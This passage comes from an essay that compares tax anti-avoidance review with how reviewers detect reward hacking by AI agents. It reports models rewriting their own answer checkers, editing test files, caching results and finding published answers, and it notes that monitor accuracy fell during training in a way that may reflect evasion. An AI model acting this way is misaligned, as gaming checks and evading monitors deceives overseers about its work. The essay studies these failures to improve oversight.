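The check for changed files did worst. The study's main text lists six deletions by Gemini, but the appendix and the results list five deletions and one edit. The deletions came after the tests had passed and did not affect the score. The edit removed a time limit, which Gabor and colleagues counted as reward hacking even though the program was correct.

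The numbers are so small that reclassifying one run would change the judge's share of wrong flags by eight percentage points. The researchers only spot-checked the runs that nothing had flagged, so the judge may have missed more than two cases.

Harder tasks seem to produce more false alarms. Gabor and colleagues compare their *EvilGenie* judge with results from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR found reward hacking in 18 of 789 runs of GPT-5, with a false alarm rate of 4.6% and a miss rate of 16.7%. If all these figures describe the same runs, about 15 flags were right and 35 were wrong. The share of flags that were right would then be 30%, compared with 75% for the *EvilGenie* judge. The two miss rates are close, so the difference comes mostly from the extra false alarms.

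### Tests in which cheating is common

A monitor can look much more reliable on a test set than it will be in use. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) built a test set called TRACE from 517 AI-generated coding sessions that software engineers checked. Reward hacking occurs in 268 of them (52%). If a monitor caught 90% of hacks and wrongly flagged 10% of legitimate runs, 91% of its flags would be correct on TRACE, compared with 32% where one run in twenty is a hack.

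In the study's headline result, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 achieved the best "Detection Rate", 63%, when it saw sessions in groups, and 45% when it saw them one at a time. The Detection Rate is an F1 score, which combines precision with the share of hacks caught, averaged over hacked and honest sessions, so 63% does not mean that the monitor caught 63% of hacks. Even without the averaging, a score of 63% could belong to a monitor that catches 63% of hacks and is right in 63% of its flags, or to one that is always right when it flags something but catches only 46% of hacks. Similarly, when Claude Opus 4.5 judged sessions one at a time, all its flags were right, but it missed most of the hacks.

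In TRACE, the three best monitoring models agreed with one another in 91% of cases, about as often as a model agreed with itself when the researchers ran it again. All the models wrongly flagged the same 3.5% of honest sessions. If three models made mistakes independently, each would have to wrongly flag about a third of the honest sessions to produce that overlap. More likely, the models share blind spots or a few sessions are mislabeled. Either way, a second model's agreement is much weaker evidence than an independent sign.

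The models did better when they could compare sessions. They were also better at identifying the type of hack when most sessions in a group were honest. A tax reviewer can similarly compare a flagged lease with ordinary leases from the same trade.

Reward hacking is common on some real tasks. Shetty and Jain (2025) tested models on making existing software run faster. They had GPT-5 judge each solution several times and took the majority verdict. About 30% of solutions were reward hacks by that measure. Some models stored earlier results instead of computing them again, and others deleted features to make the software faster.

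The 30% is the share of cases flagged, so it needs correcting before it can be used as a base rate. If the judge caught 90% of hacks and wrongly flagged 10% of legitimate solutions, the true rate of hacking would be 25%, and three quarters of the flags would be correct. Majority voting removes GPT-5's occasional errors but not those it makes every time. Even so, a flag on one of these tasks is more likely to be correct than the same flag on an ordinary *EvilGenie* problem, where hacking was rare.

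### What wrong flags do in training

Developers also use monitors while they train a model, and wrong flags then change what it learns. Researchers tested monitors in this role with Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, which they trained on programming problems. They left a loophole that let the model write its own version of the function that checked its answers. In a first run without a monitor, the model was regularly exploiting the loophole within about 100 training steps, and after training it cheated on 79% of test problems. The researchers then repeated the training with various monitors, and either penalised flagged answers or excluded them.

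A perfect monitor almost eliminated the cheating without harming the model's programming. The researchers then reversed some of the monitor's verdicts so that it was right only 90% or 70% of the time. Less accurate monitors generally left the model worse at programming, probably because they penalized some legitimate code.

The clearest example is an AI judge that caught roughly 85% to 95% of the cheating answers during training, though only about half of its verdicts were right. Those figures imply that it wrongly flagged at least half of the honest answers. Penalties based on this judge still limited the cheating, but the model learned much less programming. When the researchers left flagged answers out of training instead, two of the three runs ended in cheating. A possible explanation comes from a run with another monitor, which removed more than half of the answers, so the few cheating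 answers it missed had a much larger influence on the model.

Overall accuracy was a poor predictor of which monitor would work. A monitor that read the model's internal activity was only 80% accurate, but penalties based on it prevented cheating in every run. The artificial monitor that was 90% accurate failed in one of three runs. Accuracy combines missed cheats and false alarms, and the balance between them depends on how much cheating there is.

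Detection rates can also fall once the actor has a reason to avoid the monitor. In the runs that ended in cheating, the monitors' accuracy dropped by about 16 points from the start to the end of training. In one of these runs, the model's answers became much longer, and the AI judge was worse at assessing long answers. There were too few runs to prove that the model had learned to evade the monitors. A tax hallmark could become less useful in the same way, because promoters can redesign their schemes to avoid it, while honest businesses have no reason to change and will keep triggering it.

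## Deciding a flagged case without seeing the motive

After a case is flagged, a reviewer still has to decide it. Courts have developed several questions that the reviewer can answer from documents and results. These are best asked in a fixed order, because each answer narrows the next question.

### What the rule or task was for

Before studying the conduct, the reviewer should write down what the rule was meant to achieve. In tax, the evidence for this is the rule's wording, the neighbouring provisions, the official explanation published with the law and earlier rulings. For an AI task, it is the specification and any notes the designers made before the run. The suspect conduct can't be part of this evidence, because an official who has just uncovered a clever scheme can easily conclude that the rule existed to stop it, and every surprising case then looks like abuse.

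Some statutes state their purpose, including the one behind Australia's 40% tax on profits that large multinational groups divert abroad. The High Court of Australia's *Commissioner of Taxation v PepsiCo Inc* (2025) records that one aim of the tax is to stop groups from moving profits offshore "through contrived arrangements between related parties". A reviewer who had copied out those words would see that a contract between unrelated companies fits them poorly.

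Most statements of purpose are too general to decide a case. The United Kingdom taxes certain loans from a company to its owners to stop them taking profits as loans to avoid the tax on dividends. That purpose is clear, but a reviewer can't use it to decide what to do when the money comes from the company's subsidiary. Purposes can also conflict, as they did in the answer key to the airline test.

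### What would have happened otherwise

A tax advantage is the difference between the tax someone paid and the tax they would have paid without the suspect steps. The second figure is hypothetical, so someone has to work out what would have happened instead. The comparison can end a case early, as it did when the Lithuanian commission found that Nordcurrent would have paid less tax without its British subsidiary.

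Australian lawyers call the imagined alternative the "alternative postulate". Under Part IVA, Australia's GAAR, a court originally had to predict what the taxpayer would have done without the scheme. HSF Kramer's *The fight about the 2013 Part IVA amendments* explains why the tax office found this so hard. The alternative had to involve more tax than the real deal, but the more tax it involved, the less likely the taxpayer was to have chosen it. In the 2010 *Futuris* case, the judge rejected the tax office's alternative because it would have taxed gains on essentially the same assets twice.

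Suppose a company sells a warehouse through a chain of odd steps and owes no tax, when a plain sale would have cost it $3 million in tax. Under the old test, the company could argue that it would have kept the warehouse rather than pay that tax. In 2013, Parliament gave the courts two ways to overcome this argument. A court can disregard the scheme's steps and tax what is left. Or it can compare the deal with a "reasonable alternative", paying particular attention to the substance of the real deal and its non-tax results.

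The court must also ignore the alternative's tax cost when deciding whether the alternative is reasonable. A plain sale would have transferred the warehouse and brought in the price, so it is a reasonable alternative no matter how large the tax bill is.

### How PepsiCo divided the judges

PepsiCo and its subsidiary Stokely-Van Camp own the Pepsi, Mountain Dew and Gatorade brands. Under agreements from 2009, Schweppes Australia, an unrelated company, bottled and sold the drinks. It bought the concentrate and received the right to use the brands, but the agreements set no royalty for that right.

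Schweppes paid an Australian company in the PepsiCo group for concentrate, and that company passed nearly all the money to a group company in Singapore. *High Court confirms no royalty withholding tax and no diverted profits tax* (Pasialis and Wang, 2025) puts the Australian company's margin at about 0.05%. The American companies would have owed Australian withholding tax on any royalty Schweppes paid them. The tax office argued that part of the concentrate price was a royalty. If that failed, it argued that the companies owed diverted profits tax because they had arranged matters so that no royalty was payable.

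All seven judges rejected the claim for withholding tax, because Schweppes had paid nothing to the American companies. On the diverted profits tax they split four to three in PepsiCo's favour.

The tax office had proposed two alternatives, one in which the contract described the price as payment for everything the PepsiCo group supplied, and another in which the contract expressly included a royalty. Schweppes would have paid the same money and received the same things, so the tax office saw only a small change of wording.

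The majority (Justices Gordon, Edelman, Steward and Gleeson) read the deal differently. In their view, the concentrate price covered only the concentrate, and Schweppes promised to build up the brands in Australia in return for using them. They also relied on the two sides being unrelated and on the industry's standard contracts having no royalty. They concluded that there was no reasonable alternative and therefore no tax benefit.

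Chief Justice Gageler and Justices Jagot and Beech-Jones treated the agreements as one indivisible deal in which the price covered both concentrate and brands. Their alternative changed even less than the tax office's. PepsiCo and Stokely-Van Camp could have sold the concentrate themselves, as the contracts already allowed, for the same price.

Counting the lower courts, six of the eleven judges who considered this tax sided with PepsiCo. The evidence was just as divided. The tax office did not dispute that the concentrate price was fair, which favoured PepsiCo because a hidden royalty should have made the price look high. But both valuation experts assumed in their main methods that the payments partly covered the brands. The minority's description is perhaps closer to how a bottler would see the deal, since Pepsi concentrate is of little use to anyone who can't sell the drink as Pepsi.

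The judges largely agreed on what had happened but described it differently, and each side's counterfactual followed from its description. A reviewer can guard against this by building the counterfactual under every plausible description of the deal. If the answer changes with the description, the comparison has not settled the case, and the reviewer has to defend the description they chose.

The ruling may not help many other taxpayers. According to BDO's *PepsiCo High Court appeal*, the Australian tax office regards the facts as highly unusual and expects few similar cases.

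### When several alternatives are reasonable

Suppose a seller had three sensible ways to sell a business, with tax bills of zero, $4 million and $10 million. Australian courts have not settled which one to use when deciding whether the seller gained a tax benefit. Alvarez & Marsal (2026) report that the Full Federal Court suggested in *Hicks* that a taxpayer need only point to one reasonable alternative without a tax benefit. The High Court refused to hear the tax office's appeal.

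In September 2026 Justice Younan of the Federal Court took a different approach to the sale of the Hilton Hotel in Sydney. She held that a court may consider every reasonable alternative and doesn't have to pick the most likely one. According to Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *Part IVA* (2026), the tax benefit is then measured against the reasonable alternative that would be taxed most heavily, and the judgment does not deal with *Hicks*. The seller in the example would have a tax benefit of $10 million under *Hilton* but none under *Hicks*.

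Under *Hilton*, anyone who chooses a cheaper route over a reasonable but more expensive one has a tax benefit, so the benefit alone is very weak evidence of abuse. *Hicks*, by contrast, can clear a taxpayer before anyone asks why the deal took such a strange route. It is safer to use the counterfactual to determine whether there was an advantage and how large it might be, and to judge the conduct separately.

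Younan also rejected Hilton's proposed alternative, in which the group would have replaced debt with share capital shortly before the sale. She considered this another avoidance scheme, and comparing one scheme with another would hide the advantage of both. The difficulty with this reasoning, according to Mondaq's *Hilton*, is that the court can exclude the alternative only after deciding that the GAAR would apply to it, so it has to judge a deal that nobody carried out.

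### Whether each step has a reason of its own

Almost every large deal has a business reason. Hilton wanted to sell a valuable hotel in a strong market and keep the contract to manage it, and the court accepted that it achieved both. Those goals explained why Hilton sold the hotel, but not why it did so by selling shares in a company that had only recently come to hold the hotel's assets.

That structure made the sale harder. The company had a complicated history of debt, so the buyer raised concerns and wanted extra warranties. Soon after the purchase, the buyer moved the hotel into a structure it preferred. According to a memorandum to Hilton's investment committee, the group had chosen its structure "for tax reasons". Hilton lost, so the tax office could keep the roughly A$173.3 million it had added to Hilton's taxable income.

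A reviewer can test each step by asking what the parties would have lost without it, apart from the tax saving. If the buyer would have received the same hotel with fewer warranties, the step has no visible business reason. The two extra steps in the South African takeover failed this test in the same way.

The step may also be a sale that looks ordinary by itself. *Billabong co-founder loses Part IVA appeal in Merchant case* (Santhebennur, 2026) reports a November 2026 ruling about Gordon Merchant, who co-founded the surfwear company Billabong. His family trust sold Billabong shares to a pension fund that he also controlled, producing a capital loss of A$56.6 million. The High Court of Australia's *Commissioner of Taxation v. Merchant & Anor* states that the sale was at market value and that the loss became useful when other shares later produced a gain. All seven judges upheld the cancellation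 of the loss and agreed that the sale was a "purely internal transfer".

An investor who sells a fallen share to a stranger can no longer gain if its price recovers. Merchant could still benefit from a recovery because his pension fund had bought the shares. A fair price therefore wasn't enough to rule out avoidance, although a pension fund might have its own good reasons to buy a share.

This test favours people who keep good records. In *Hilton*, the court counted the lack of documented commercial reasons against the taxpayer. That is reasonable for a hotel group with an investment committee, but a family business may settle the same question in conversation and write nothing down. Records are also weaker evidence than they seem if an adviser drafted them with a later dispute in mind. Letters from a bank or a buyer are better evidence, because the bank or buyer had no interest in the seller's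 tax.

### Comparing with what others do

The British tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), accepts in its guidance that taxpayers can often properly choose between several courses of action. But according to Tax Journal's *Examining HMRC's GAAR guidance* (2013), HMRC also warns that the general anti-abuse rule (GAAR) will often catch results achieved through "contrived or abnormal steps". To decide whether a step is abnormal, a reviewer needs to know what is normal in the taxpayer's trade.

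PepsiCo had unusually good evidence of this. It had sold concentrate to independent bottlers since the early 1900s, and its competitors worked in a similar way. The tax office pointed to three agreements, from Vietnam, Thailand and Korea, in which the group charged a royalty. The majority gave them little weight because they covered water and juice rather than concentrate.

The age of a practice matters more than how common it is. If a practice is older than the tax, nobody can have invented it to avoid the tax, but one that spread soon after the tax came in may just be a popular avoidance scheme. An old practice can still take on a new purpose, and the PepsiCo minority noted that the companies gave no detailed evidence of why they still used this pricing in 2009.

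New strategies do badly here because the first company to try one can't cite anyone who has done it before. DRW's bids looked strange partly because no other trader had noticed what the contract was worth. An AI system that finds a solution its testers have never seen faces the same problem. If reviewers treat a lack of precedent as evidence of abuse, they will wrongly flag the most inventive people and systems more often than anyone else.

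For new conduct, a reviewer can ask whether someone who could not benefit from the suspected advantage would do the same. A charity that pays no tax has no tax reason to put its building in a separate company. If charities do so anyway, to protect the building from claims against their other activities, the structure has a use apart from tax. Finding no such examples proves little, since a charity may not face the same business problem.

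### Who has to prove it

The answers to these questions are often uncertain, and the result then depends on who bears the burden of proof. In EU law, the tax authority must first produce some evidence of abuse, as the Court of Justice held in *Eqiom*, and the taxpayer may then try to rebut it.

In Australia, the taxpayer must prove that the tax bill is too high. Showing that the tax office's alternative is unreasonable is not enough, because another alternative might still produce a tax benefit. But the High Court accepted that PepsiCo could win by showing that there was no reasonable alternative. The majority expected this to happen only in unusual cases.

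In South Africa, a taxpayer who obtained a tax benefit must show that this was not the arrangement's sole or main purpose. Mondaq's *Constitutional Court Gives A New Reach To The GAAR In Absa Case* describes a case in which Absa Bank had invested about R1.9 billion in preference shares. Absa maintained that it did not know that other companies further down the chain had turned taxable interest into exempt dividends. The court judged the bank by its actions rather than its knowledge and ruled against it.

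A good argument for putting the burden of proof on taxpayers is that they have the documents and know who made each decision. But missing evidence then counts as guilt. If nobody can find out why a company adopted its pricing in 2009, the company may lose in Australia, while in the EU the tax authority may lose because it can't make its initial case. The burden of proof therefore affects how many flags are judged correct, even when the conduct is the same.

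Taxpayers have a real chance to rebut only if they know which steps the authority objects to and what it compares them with, and can reply before it imposes the penalty. In the American seizures of cash deposits, most interviews with the owners took place after investigators had taken the money.

The reply also has to be good evidence. Hilton's expert had not seen important documents about the sale, so the judge gave the expert's evidence less weight. She accepted parts of a senior executive's statement only as proof of what the executive believed, because the statement did not explain how the executive's experience supported the opinions.

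### The British panel

The United Kingdom gives taxpayers more protection. Its GAAR covers arrangements with a tax advantage as a main purpose, but only if they are also abusive. Under the double reasonableness test set out in ICAS's *Dirty dozen*, an arrangement is abusive if entering into it or carrying it out "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action".

Because of the repeated word, a reviewer who thinks a scheme unreasonable must also consider whether a sensible person could think it reasonable. If so, the GAAR does not apply. When it does apply, the penalty can reach 60% of the tax, according to Ross Martin's *More GAAR Advisory Panel opinions in HMRC's favour*.

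HMRC generally can't use the GAAR until it has referred the arrangement, or an equivalent one, to an independent advisory panel. Three members consider the case and normally give an opinion within 60 days of receiving the material. Tax Adviser's *A review of cases that have gone to the GAAR panel* lists the possible outcomes: the course of action was reasonable, it was not, or the panel can't tell from the information it has. A court must take the opinion into account but doesn't have to follow it.

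The GAAR Advisory Panel has rarely sided with taxpayers. Its first four opinions all favoured HMRC, and so did the *GAAR Advisory Panel opinion of 16 December 2020* (2021), about an artificial repayment of a loan to a company's owner. Its first opinion in favour of a taxpayer came in April 2022.

This record doesn't show that HMRC's suspicions are nearly always right. HMRC chooses which cases to refer and has every reason to refer the worst ones first. Some opinions also cover nearly identical schemes. The second and third dealt with close copies of the scheme in the first, which rewarded employees with gold bullion. The public record is also incomplete. The government's page *Tax avoidance* (2017) states that it includes only opinions that officials can anonymise.

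### Whether the safeguards let abuse through

The 2022 opinion is the best evidence for the view that these protections go too far. Pinsent Masons (2022) describes a company, Z, that lent £10.8 million to its director and majority shareholder, M. Tax is due on such a loan if it is still outstanding nine months after the company's year ends. Shortly before each deadline, M repaid Z with money borrowed from Z's own subsidiary, Y.

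The panel found that the arrangements "clearly set out to defeat the policy objectives" of the law and exploited a gap in it, but still considered them a reasonable course of action. The law's rules against recycling loans didn't cover loans from another company in the group, and the panel thought this omission too big and obvious for the GAAR to fix.

The arrangement defeated the law's purpose, so HMRC was right to flag it, and the safeguard cleared a case of abuse. The reasoning also has the uncomfortable consequence that a taxpayer who exploits a large gap is safer than one who exploits a small one.

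Some arguments support the panel. A large and obvious omission is more likely to be deliberate than a small one, and anyone planning their affairs from the text would have found this one. Y charged a commercial rate of interest, and its loan to M could become taxable in turn, so M had probably delayed the tax more than escaped it. Parliament could also close the gap for everyone, although it had not done so by July 2022.

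The objection is right about some cases, but on balance it doesn't justify dropping the protection. A weaker test would have caught M, but it would also expose people to a 60% penalty in cases where sensible reviewers disagree. It is better to require strong proof before punishing anyone and much less proof before changing the rule. If officials find a gap, they can ask Parliament to close it without deciding whether the first person to use it did wrong. This works only if Parliament acts quickly, because everyone who uses the gap in the meantime keeps what they gain.

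### The same questions for an AI system

AI evaluators are better placed in this respect, because they can usually close a loophole the same day. They can then run the task again and see what the AI does without the loophole.

Suppose an agent passes 18 of 20 programming tasks when it can edit the test files. The evaluator locks the files and reruns the tasks, and the agent passes 9. About half of its original passes seem to have depended on access to the tests. The evaluator still has to read the runs, because the comparison doesn't show which ones cheated, and locking the files may also have blocked honest work, such as adding a line to a test to find a bug.

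An evaluator can get better evidence of purpose by rerunning the task so that editing the files no longer affects the score. The files stay editable, but the evaluator tells the agent that only a separate set of hidden tests will count. If the edits stop, the agent was probably making them for the score. If they continue, they probably have another cause, such as the tidying habit behind Gemini's deletions in *EvilGenie*. The agent must know about the change, or the second run will only repeat the first.

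Running an agent again shows what it tends to do, but a reviewer can judge a single piece of work by checking it against the real goal. Suppose someone asks an agent to speed up a payroll program that takes 60 seconds, and the new version takes five. The reviewer tries it on a month of data the agent has never seen. If it now takes 58 seconds, the agent probably stored the old answers. If it takes six and every payslip is correct, the program is faster in the way its owner wanted, even if the code looks odd.

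When the goal is less clear, the task's designers can judge the result, preferably before they know the score, because designers who hear that the grader rejected a solution will tend to look for its faults. The reviewer can mix the flagged solution with a few ordinary ones and ask the designers which ones do what they wanted. The Australian rule that judges must ignore an alternative's tax cost has a similar aim.

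The designers should see the route only after they have judged the result. They may then object to the route for a separate reason, for example because the agent opened files it had no permission to read. The reviewer should record the two judgments separately, since a good result doesn't excuse a forbidden method and is still good if the method was merely strange.

Automatic flags can have low precision, so they should only select runs for people to review. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 describes this arrangement for Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. A model that can search the web might find a published answer instead of working one out. A program can flag runs where this may have happened, but a person has to read them to see whether the page the model found contained the answer or only useful background. People should also read a random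 sample of unflagged runs.

An agent can't defend itself as a taxpayer can, so a colleague can take its side and look for the best innocent explanation before the reviewer decides. A model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to its purpose because newer models solve more problems without writing out their steps.

### One case from flag to decision

In an invented example, the law gives businesses a tax credit of 30% of what they pay for new electric buses. Northline, a coach operator, gets 20 buses in this way:

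1. The manufacturer sells the buses to Northline's sister company for £8 million.
2. The sister company sells them for £10 million to a new company in the same group, which has no staff.
3. The new company borrows the price from a bank and leases the buses to Northline.
4. Northline deposits £1 million with the bank as security for the rent.

Everyone signs on the same day. The new company claims a £3 million credit. The sister company has old losses, so it pays no tax on its profit. A tax officer flags the case because the buyer has no staff, some of the money returns to the lender, and the parties planned every step in advance.

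| Question | What the reviewer finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| What was the credit for? | The official explanation of the law says it should help businesses pay for electric buses | Northline has the buses, so some credit is due |
| What would have happened otherwise? | Without the resale, the buses would have cost £8 million and the credit would be £2.4 million | Suspected advantage of £0.6 million |
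| Does each step have a reason? | The bank's letter requires a separate company, a deposit and signing on one day; it does not mention the resale | Only the resale is still suspect |
| What do others do? | Other operators use separate leasing companies, but none resells the buses first | The lease is normal; the resale needs an explanation |
| Can the group rebut this? | Invoices show that the sister company fitted charging equipment worth £0.2 million | The proper cost is £8.2 million |
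| Could a sensible person defend the rest? | The other £1.8 million paid for nothing | Refuse £0.54 million of the credit |

The second row is the easiest to get wrong. Without the credit, Northline would probably have bought diesel buses. Compared with that outcome, the whole £3 million is an advantage, and so is the credit of every other business that the law persuaded to buy electric buses. The reviewer should therefore compare what Northline did with what it would have done if the credit were available but the resale were not.

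The reviewer could not have decided the case from the fourth row alone. If Northline had been the first operator to lease buses through a separate company, the reviewer would have found no similar leases, but would still have found the reason for the structure in the bank's letter.

The burden of proof matters in the fifth row. If the group had lost its invoices and had to prove its costs, it would have lost another £60,000 of credit for equipment it really fitted.

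The new company keeps £2.46 million of its £3 million claim. The features that caused the flag all came from the bank's conditions. The abuse was in the resale price, which none of those features showed.
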